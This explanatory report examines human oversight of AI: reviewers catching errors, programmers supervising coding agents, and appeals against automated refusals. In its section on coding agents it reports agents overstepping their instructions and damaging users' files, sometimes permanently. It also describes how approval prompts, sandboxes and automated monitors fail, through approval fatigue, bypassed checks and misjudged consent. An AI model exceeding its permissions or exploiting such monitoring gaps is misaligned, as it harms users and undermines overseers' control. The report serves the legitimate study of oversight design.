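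Airports have a more promising way of dealing with rare errors. Their scanners insert fictional weapons into some X-ray images and immediately show the operator whether she caught them. A benefits agency could do the same by planting refusals with known errors in its reviewers' queues. That would make errors less rare and let the agency measure the share of wrong refusals each reviewer catches, a figure few agencies have. The agency would need to plant sound refusals too, or reviewers might learn to overturn anything that looked odd.

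A second reviewer can also help. The EDPS distinguishes between one who checks the first reviewer's decision and one who decides independently, and deciding independently avoids anchoring on the first decision. Either arrangement can double the cost, so agencies will presumably keep them for serious cases.

Dividing a task between people and AI may be better than having both do the same work. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the finding is exploratory and the experiments may have differed in other ways. In an appeal, software could check the arithmetic and dates while a person hears the claimant and judges whether her reasons are good enough.

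### What an applicant can tell a reviewer

Nearly all of these experiments are a poor model of an appeal because the right answer depends on material that both the AI and the human reviewer can see. In Los Angeles, the research assistants judged each case by its documents. A file could meet all seven requirements even if the company had sued the wrong woman, one who shared the borrower's name. The research assistants could not have discovered this however carefully they read the file, but the defendant would have known it immediately.

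When an applicant complains, the reviewer no longer has to search 55 pages for an error that probably isn't there. The applicant tells her where to look and may bring a document that the system never had. She only has to recognise that one new fact makes a difference, which doesn't require her to be a better judge than the AI in general. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how many wrong refusals a reviewer can correct when the applicant has good evidence.

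The experiments may also underestimate how many sound refusals a reviewer would overturn. Applicants can be mistaken or dishonest, and a moving story may persuade a reviewer who would have judged the file correctly. Laboratory participants seldom face anyone who will suffer from their decision. They also don't fear for their jobs, unlike the doctors who knew that the dog's prescriptions were in the wrong record and still would not override the software.

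To test whether human reviewers catch AI errors, researchers could take several hundred refusals they know to be right or wrong, and arrange for half of the errors to be impossible to find without information from the claimant. Actors could play the claimants, some honest and some not. One group of reviewers would see only the file, another would also read a written complaint, and a third would talk to the claimant. Comparing how many wrong refusals each group corrected, and how many right ones it overturned, would show how much the complaint and the conversation help. An AI reviewer could take the same test.

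Even that experiment would work only for questions whose answers the researchers could know in advance. It could test whether reviewers discover that Anna's papers were late because her mother was dying, but not whether they were right to decide that this was a good enough excuse.

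## How people supervise AI agents at work

Most laboratory tests of reviewers last no more than a few hours, but many programmers now supervise AI agents for half the working week. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public interface around the start of 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

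Programmers are an imperfect guide to the rights of the public, though. A programmer usually chooses the agent, tells it what to do and gains from the time it saves, and she mostly risks her own work if she stops checking it. Software is also unusually easy to check, because she can run it to see whether it works. Someone who asks a benefits agency for human review is subject to a system that other people chose for their own reasons, and could lose the money for rent if a caseworker stops checking it.

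### Why approval prompts multiply

An AI model by itself only produces text. A program around it, called a harness, carries out the actions requested in that text, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness checks each request against its rules, then runs it, refuses it, or pauses for the user's approval. It returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

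Approval prompts are frequent because a harness cannot reliably determine from a command's text what the command will do. Blocking the usual command for deleting files achieves little, since an agent can delete files in many other ways, and a routine-looking command may run a script that could do anything. A harness configured to be cautious therefore has to request approval for many harmless commands.

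The main alternative to approving each action is a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can work without asking. But ordinary tasks often need files outside it. When a command fails because of this, many harnesses prompt the user to approve running it again without the sandbox, and after enough of these prompts some users turn the sandbox off. Others develop approval fatigue, which means they pay less attention to requests after approving many, most of them harmless.

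Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 105 involved user review. In 80 of those, the user had let the software approve actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (some reports involved both). One user saw a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

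These figures don't measure how often approval fails, because hardly anyone files a report when a prompt has worked. Careless users appear to be only part of the problem, since weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 of the reports and mistakes by the model to 168. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% caused permanent damage.

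### What users do when the software asks

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted than a single command is, although some users may reject a good plan because they have changed their minds.

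A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point either bypassed the checks or turned off approval prompts for commands.

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic interprets these differences as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who distrust agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

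Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to measure how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

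Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

Anthropic sells the product that did so well in this test. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people protecting their own work might pay more attention. Even so, the gap is large enough that it would probably remain after a substantial correction. The result agrees with the laboratory findings on automation bias and rare errors.

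Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so asking about their intentions can be useful even if asking them whether a command is safe is not.

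### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output roughly doubled in ten months.

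Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages hide how much the total grew. Applying them to the rise in volume gives a rough picture of what people did with every 100 pull requests before the order, and with the 310 that replaced them:

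| Human review | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore carefully reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention and handled the extra work by clicking "approve".

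Lighter review did no visible harm. The share of code changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who started using AI. A generous interpretation is that much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or that automated reviewers caught the problems people used to catch.

He and colleagues are more cautious, because reversions are a weak measure of quality that misses undiscovered defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code. Reversions can also fall as a share of all changes simply because the total has grown. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing it, and people were examining less of the code. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't rule out a slow decline.

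A benefits agency would find errors even harder to detect than a software company would, because faulty software tends to crash or annoy paying customers, whereas someone who has wrongly lost a benefit may just give up.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

More time for each review would presumably have helped that company's reviewers, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) see a deeper problem. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing away the abilities needed to supervise agents.

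Their argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Someone who delegates her work to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, so her skills fade. She also loses track of what the agent is doing and starts to rely on shortcuts. For instance, experienced developers have assumed that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

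A tired reviewer's approvals may make the next agent harder to supervise. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train or adjust an agent, they may unintentionally favour confident summaries that are easy to skim and accept.

This last step is a prediction, and the evidence for the earlier ones is uneven. Some of it comes from users' own accounts and some from a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The colonoscopy studies described earlier have conflicting results on whether skills fade at all. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant within a single session, which looks like fatigue rather than a loss of skill. An employer can relieve fatigue with breaks, but breaks won't help a caseworker who has forgotten how to assess a claim.

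Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both problems:

- Deliberate friction makes the supervisor think before she approves. She might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change her mind.
- Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. Regular unaided work also keeps their skills in use.
- Separation of roles means that the person who approves an agent's work does not benefit from approving it. Employers should also drop output targets that discourage careful checking.

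They would also plant known errors in the agent's work, as airports do with X-ray images, and treat a missed error as a sign that the supervisor needs a break or more training. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against its staff. Users may also dislike systems that slow them down. The company that doubled its output had set the kind of target that Mitchell and colleagues would remove.

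Some people expect supervisors to adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. However, Anthropic's figures on interruptions give some support to the expectation that supervisors will adapt, because experienced users seem to develop another way of supervising.

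Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who would rely on better explanations and logs. They think better tools would help, but a tired supervisor may not read an explanation closely, and no screen design can make up for a shift that is too long. They are more skeptical that well-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training AI on people's approval will not help if people approve things without thinking.

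Their reply is less effective against the narrower claim that automated checks already supervise routine commands better than people do. Anthropic's experiment supports that claim, and developers have begun to act on it.

### Asking only about consequential actions

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check, because the user can easily inspect and undo the edits. A second AI model examines riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

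Cursor, a rival coding tool, has made a similar change for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations.

Zhong and colleagues built a system that moves most of the user's review to the end. It holds all the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the user sees a list of changes to her files instead of hundreds of commands. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. Nobody can undo a password leak, so the system prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

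According to Anthropic, one software team at Adobe has agents build and check the pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the work once it is finished. This resembles the selective dispatch in the cost model, except that reviewers see a complete result rather than a stream of requests.

### Chains of agents across organisations

A programmer who reviews her agent's work at the end can normally see everything it did. That becomes harder when several agents share a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government's industry department, uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can meaningfully check. Each additional agent adds more actions to review. The reasoning is also split among them, so no single record explains the outcome.

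Handing over a task can also make it look more legitimate than it is. When one Claude agent delegates to another, the second receives the instruction as if it had come from the user, even if it originated with the first agent. Anthropic therefore runs one check when the first agent delegates the task and another when the second returns its work.

A single organisation can inspect and stop all of its own agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from two harder situations, one in which several organisations' agents work under shared rules, and one in which agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the housing-support example, suppose the payroll record came from a payroll company's agent, which relied on another company to match names. A reviewer at the agency can restore the claimant's payment, but she can't correct the name-matching company's records or stop its agent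 from giving a bank the same wrong answer. Shared rules could require the three organisations to keep compatible records and name a person responsible for each agent. On the open internet, the reviewer might not know whose agent had supplied the answer.

An organisation can end up with an outside agent in its system without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that this happens as soon as a customer uses an agent to deal with a system designed for human customers.

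One proposal for agents that a single organisation controls is to limit each reviewer's workload. The organisation would track how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the system and how many planted errors they catch. If the workload exceeded the limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less urgent ones or add reviewers. The proposal would also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, so that people review only actions that are irreversible or unfamiliar, or that have serious effects.

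### When the supervisor is not the user

Programmers' experience is strong evidence against requiring a person to approve every routine decision before it takes effect. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require human approval of every action, and should ask instead whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The company has an obvious commercial interest in this position, but the independent study of file misuse supports the same conclusion. The argument is weaker against a rule that covers only a few serious decisions, such as the EU's requirement that a human decide whether to suspend a platform worker's account, because someone who decides three suspensions a day can consider each one far more carefully than someone who clicks through 300 prompts.

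Review on request is more like interrupting an agent. Programmers most often interrupt an agent to give it information it lacked, and many people who appeal a decision presumably want to do the same. But unlike a programmer, who can stop the agent herself, a claimant has to persuade an official to do it.

When an official turns off the prompts, the claimant loses protection and may never find out, whereas a programmer who does so mostly gives up her own. One settings change could also affect many people. Anthropic reports that Garner Health used centrally managed settings to make automated checking the default for all 550 employees. A public agency could remove human checks from every claim just as easily, so a law that protects claimants should not leave that choice to a reviewer or her manager.

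Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential enough for a person to see. Coding tools largely base this on whether the user can undo the action. An agency can reverse a refused claim with one database entry, so its software might class refusals as low-risk, even though a tenant could lose her flat before the correction and be unable to get it back. For a public service, the test should be whether the claimant can recover from the mistake.

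The workload limit that Reid and colleagues propose would be more useful to claimants than telling reviewers again to stay alert. If an agency had more cases than its reviewers could handle properly, its AI agents would have to stop ending people's benefits until the reviewers caught up. Payments would continue, which would give the agency a good financial reason to hire more reviewers.

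## Who appeals automated decisions, and how often they win

Making AI agents wait for their reviewers would help people who have already asked for a review, but most people never ask. When private insurers refuse to pay for older Americans' treatment, or Facebook removes posts by users in the EU, people challenge only about one in ten of the decisions. Those who do often win, but that doesn't show that most of the decisions are wrong or that the appeals work well.

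### Refusals of medical care

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval, called prior authorisation, for many expensive treatments. They made 52.8 million of these decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (roughly 470,000), and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed refusals (roughly 380,000).

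The insurer hears the first appeal itself. If it upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

Reversals look less common in the newest figures, which cover only the largest insurers and weight them by membership. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the standard refusals that people appealed in 2025. Privately managed Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, reversed 47%, and insurers in the federal marketplace, where people buy their own insurance, reversed 43%.

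Reversal rates are highest for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests, patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7%, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's Payer Issues.

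An insurer that reverses nearly every appealed denial is hardly separating good cases from bad ones. Its first decisions may be very poor, or it may give way to almost anyone who objects. KFF also mentions a more innocent possibility, that the original request lacked a document the appeal supplied.

These appeals took about six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. Patients often stay in hospital while they wait. Six days is a long wait for someone who is ready to leave hospital and has nowhere suitable to go, even though most appeals take longer.

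### How much of this is automated?

None of these figures separates decisions made by software from decisions made by people. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in which 84% used AI or machine learning, but that figure covers a range of tasks, including disease management as well as prior authorisation.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, an AI program used by naviHealth. This UnitedHealth subsidiary handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's study. Patients and their families allege in a proposed class action that the companies used the program to deny care. A judge let their contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had said in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court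 has not yet decided that question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how the program works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions.

The case was still going in August. According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one measure of damages is the "price premium" that members paid for their insurance. If the claim succeeds, a court may have to work out how much a promise of human decisions is worth.

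The refusal rates do not clearly show that nH Predict led to more refusals. NaviHealth refused 14% of nursing-facility requests, but Becker's Payer Issues reports that it refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth has given the court evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either of these. The comparison is rough because the kinds of care differ. But the court also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both together, it is hard to tell which of them contributed to the increase.

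### Reserving refusals for clinicians

Several states now require a clinician to make or approve refusals. In California, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make a final decision about medical necessity, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity, according to the American Medical Association. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly lets AI speed up approvals but requires a clinician to review and approve refusals. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists a similar Washington law.

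Obeying these laws takes less work than it sounds because they apply only to refusals. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals, the work would take about 680,000 hours, or roughly 380 people working full time for a year, across plans with 33 million members.

But Medicare Advantage already had such a rule in 2024. Federal regulations required a health professional to review refusals based on medical necessity, and insurers still reversed 95% of the nursing-facility refusals that people appealed. The clinicians may have lacked information, or they may have approved whatever refusals they were given. Either way, people still needed a right to appeal after a clinician had been involved in the first decision.

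The state laws also have limited reach. KFF notes that most workers with employer insurance are in self-funded plans, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override many state AI laws, and it isn't clear whether the insurance laws would survive.

### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people a free way to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave reported material online. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

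Europeans have filed 165 million internal appeals with platforms under the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on a personal website, gives a more recent tally based on the platforms' own filings. In the second half of 2025, large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them. The reversal rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN.

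The first decision can be highly automated. From January to June 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content in the EU, 81% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). On TikTok, software made 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026 without human review, Social Media Today reports.

| Decisions | Adverse decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Time for an appeal | Who hears it first |
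|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | – | The insurer |
| Nursing-facility requests, June 2024 | 12% of requests | 18% | 95% | About 6 days on average | The insurer |
| Facebook content removals in the EU, first half of 2025 | 23.8 million | About 9% | About 35% | Median of 0.9 hours | Meta |
| Facebook account terminations in the EU, first half of 2025 | 108.7 million | About 3% | About 23% | Median of 0.9 hours | Meta |

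The Facebook percentages are approximate because some complaints concern earlier decisions. The median time also includes Instagram. Most of the terminated accounts fell under "account integrity", and people who run fake accounts probably rarely complain.

A median of 54 minutes is fast enough to raise the question of what the human reviewer did. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 20 does not entitle every complainant to a human reviewer. They think it requires staff to supervise the complaint system as a whole, which staff could do better by studying representative samples than by glancing at every disputed post. They make an exception for people who lose their entire account, and say these people should generally be able to appeal to a person.

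The reference to supervision supports them, but the words "not solely" fit less well. Those words apply to the decisions themselves and most naturally mean that a person takes some part in each one.

Human review of every complaint looks expensive but not impossible, though Griffin and Stallman also think it would be impractical. Maynard's tally includes 45.3 million complaints, and leaves out 17.8 million to Google Search, for which Google gave no outcomes. Spending one minute on each complaint in the tally would take about 755,000 hours, or some 840 full-time reviewers over six months. Spending five minutes on each would take about 4,200 reviewers. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU this year, and Meta about 5,900, though those moderators have other work.

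Both companies are instead reducing their number of human moderators. TikTok had 6,354 in the EU in October 2024 and has since cut that number by about two-fifths, despite a small recent increase. Social Media Today reports that Meta's number has fallen from about 7,700 earlier in 2026 and that the company plans to replace human moderators with AI.

### Robodebt

Appeals can correct individual decisions while the faulty system that made them keeps running. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported with an average taken from their annual tax records. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The software would count that amount as unreported income in the months when she had no work. She would have to disprove the resulting debt,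 sometimes with payslips several years old.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard social security appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed his decisions to a higher level nor stopped averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, so other people with the same problem could not easily find out that he had rejected the method. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for one woman's debt. The following year it agreed to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A royal commission examined the scheme in 2023.

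Reviewers found the error more than two years before the government abandoned the method. One appeal can correct thousands of decisions, as Citron hopes, only if the agency wants to know it is wrong or someone can force it to act.

### What a reversal rate leaves out

Nobody can work out how often a system is wrong from appeals alone, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Take 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals. At the 2024 rates, people appeal 115 of them and insurers reverse 93. Nobody looks again at the other 885. Two imaginary insurers could both produce these results, even if every reversal corrected a real mistake and reviewers never made one:

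| Per 1,000 refusals | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 600 |
| Wrong refusals that people appeal | 93 | 93 |
| Sound refusals that people appeal | 22 | 22 |
| Reversal rate | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appeals | 107 | 507 |

Insurer B is wrong three times as often, but its appeal and reversal rates are the same. On these assumptions, the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

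The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference to how the figures sound. Out of 1,000 requests for care, insurers refuse about 77, patients appeal nine, and insurers reverse seven. Those seven reversals are about four-fifths of appeals but only 0.7% of all decisions, so critics can accurately cite the first figure and insurers the second.

Meta reports that it later reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram, though it acknowledges that some of the items it restored weren't errors and that it doesn't restore every error. For ordinary Facebook content, the rate was 23.1% in Italian and 5.9% in Slovenian. The software may be more accurate in Slovenian, or Slovenian users may appeal less often.

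A regulator can find out by having experts review a few hundred files chosen at random. In the example, 12% of Insurer A's unappealed refusals are wrong, compared with 57% of Insurer B's, so the review would easily distinguish the two insurers. This is a good reason to adopt the random checks that Martin and colleagues recommend.

### People who never ask

The evidence suggests that people with good cases don't always appeal, so a low appeal rate can be a cause for concern. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for non-emergency ambulance transport in traditional, government-run Medicare and won 26.3% of the time. For certain medical equipment and supplies, they appealed only 1.5% of refusals but won 63.9% of the time. An ambulance company facing the loss of a long series of trips probably has more reason to appeal than a patient who needs one piece of equipment.

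Facebook shows a similar mismatch between how often people appeal and how often they win. Complaints about removals for hateful conduct amounted to 21% of those removals, and Meta restored the content in 12% of cases. For cybersecurity removals, the figures were 3% and 94%. People may complain about hateful-conduct removals because the accusation angers them, but may not bother to complain about a removed link when they can post another. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Of the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51%).

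Not knowing how to appeal is another obstacle. Questions about refusals make up nearly a third of calls to the Medicare Rights Center's helpline, and the organisation often hears from people who don't know how to begin or are too ill to wait. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40% of nursing-facility requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of those from everyone else. Many of these residents presumably depend on a relative or staff member to appeal for them.

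The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's appeal process makes it difficult for users to give their reasons or send supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, reviewers often have to reconsider a post without any new information from the user.

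### Appeals written with AI

AI tools could remove much of this difficulty. KFF describes services, some free, that write an appeal letter using a patient's medical information, the insurer's documents and clinical guidelines. Doctors and hospitals can use the same technology.

The number of extra appeals these tools have produced is much harder to establish. The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then stayed almost level in 2024, but those figures are too old to show the effect of current AI agents. The 2025 figures do not help either, because insurers must publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number they receive.

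Complaints can also multiply for reasons other than chatbots. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes with social media platforms, received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025. During that year it started accepting disputes about Instagram and about suspended accounts, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) attributes the record number in March to strong engagement from user groups.

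Suppose AI tools quadrupled the number of appeals in Medicare Advantage, from 470,000 to about 1.9 million a year, and the extra cases were weaker, so the reversal rate halved to 40%. Insurers would reverse about 750,000 refusals a year instead of 380,000. Each reversal would take 2.5 reviews instead of 1.2, but a 40% success rate is still far above the break-even point in the cost model. But if insurers hired no more reviewers, they would finish the first year with a backlog of three years' work. The few patients who now appeal while waiting for a place in a nursing facility would be better off with today's system.

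More appeals might also lead to fewer refusals. Insurers today fully reverse fewer than 100 of every 1,000 refusals, so they have little financial reason to get the rest right. If AI made appealing effortless, insurers would more often have to pay for both a review and the treatment they had wrongly refused.

The case for more appeals is weaker where little is at stake and few succeed. Platforms already limit appeals by suspending people who repeatedly make manifestly unfounded complaints, as the DSA allows. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025. YouTube made 1.52 million of them, about one for every five complaints it decided. We can't tell from the count how many of those users relied on AI, or how many had also made a valid complaint.

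Fees deter honest people as well as abusive ones, as Britain's experience with employment tribunals showed. The EU governments' proposal on abusive data-protection requests is narrower, but it could also affect honest people.

AI triage is more promising if institutions allow software to grant appeals but require a person to reject them. This would extend the logic of the state insurance laws from the initial decision to the appeal. The software would correct obvious mistakes within minutes, leaving reviewers more time for everything else. People would learn which arguments lead the software to grant an appeal, so an insurer would have to check a sample of the successful ones. A strict reading of Article 20(6) would still require platforms to have some human involvement, even though people who won would be unlikely to object to its absence.

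### Independent and automatic review

A company that hears appeals against its own decisions has mixed motives, and an outside reviewer may make it handle them more carefully, even if that reviewer hears few cases. The inspector general has suggested that this happens in Medicare Advantage, where an independent reviewer automatically examines any refusal an insurer upholds. Medicaid plans and marketplace insurers do not face this automatic check, and KFF notes that its absence may help explain their lower reversal rates. Centene's results are consistent with that explanation, since it reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage but 54% in the marketplace. However, UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid with no automatic outside review, which the explanation does not account for well.

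Europe's outside bodies for platform disputes have much less power. Appeals Centre Europe, which is free to use for people submitting disputes, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. About half were eligible. It issued over 10,200 decisions, after an average of 65 days. In the nearly 3,000 cases where its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In the remaining decisions, 72% of the total, the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the content.

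A default win can be worth very little, because the decisions are not binding and platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried them out. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where the loss is often greatest. More than 5,000 of these disputes were eligible, but the centre obtained the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. Some users have done better. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude, and Meta restored the picture the following March, with access limited to adults.

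Maynard counts 14,989 disputes received by outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided, but default decisions may account for much of that rate. An independent body needs the power to obtain the file and enforce its decisions, and people need to know it exists.

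None of this helps people who never appeal. The Medicare Rights Center has proposed escalating certain claims automatically, and nursing-facility refusals would be a good place to start. For every 1,000 requests, insurers refuse about 120, and patients appeal 22 of those. If an independent clinician reviewed the other 98 and even a quarter of those refusals were wrong, about 25 more people would get care, compared with the 21 who now win on appeal. At the cost model's $30 a review, the extra reviews would cost $2,940, or about $120 for each person helped. A clinician's time would cost several times that, but still far less than a stay in a nursing facility.

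Extending automatic review to all 4.1 million refusals would be harder to justify. It would recreate the long queue of mostly routine cases in which reviewers stop paying attention, and many of the patients would not want a second opinion. Regulators could instead require automatic review for any category in which most appeals succeed, and stop requiring it once a random sample showed that first decisions had improved. This would give insurers a reason to improve those decisions and protect patients who did not know they could appeal.

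## Opting out: human alternatives in customer service, banking and payments

Automatic review would protect people who never appeal, but it starts only after a system has refused them something. An opt-out lets people avoid the system from the start. A company can easily offer an opt-out while many of its customers still deal with staff, but once nearly everyone uses the automated channel, the company has to keep trained staff available for a small minority.

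### Do people want a human?

In surveys, consumers usually say they prefer a person to an AI assistant. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. However, only about 23% of all respondents would wait more than five minutes, and about 13% would wait 11 minutes or more.

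Many people also say they would accept better AI. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which only 13.6% trusted AI with complex service requests, but 85% said they were likely to embrace an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. Parloa, which commissioned the poll, sells AI service agents and has a commercial interest in this result. Still, 36% of respondents named long holds or repeated transfers as their worst frustration, compared with 26% who named a bot that didn't understand them.

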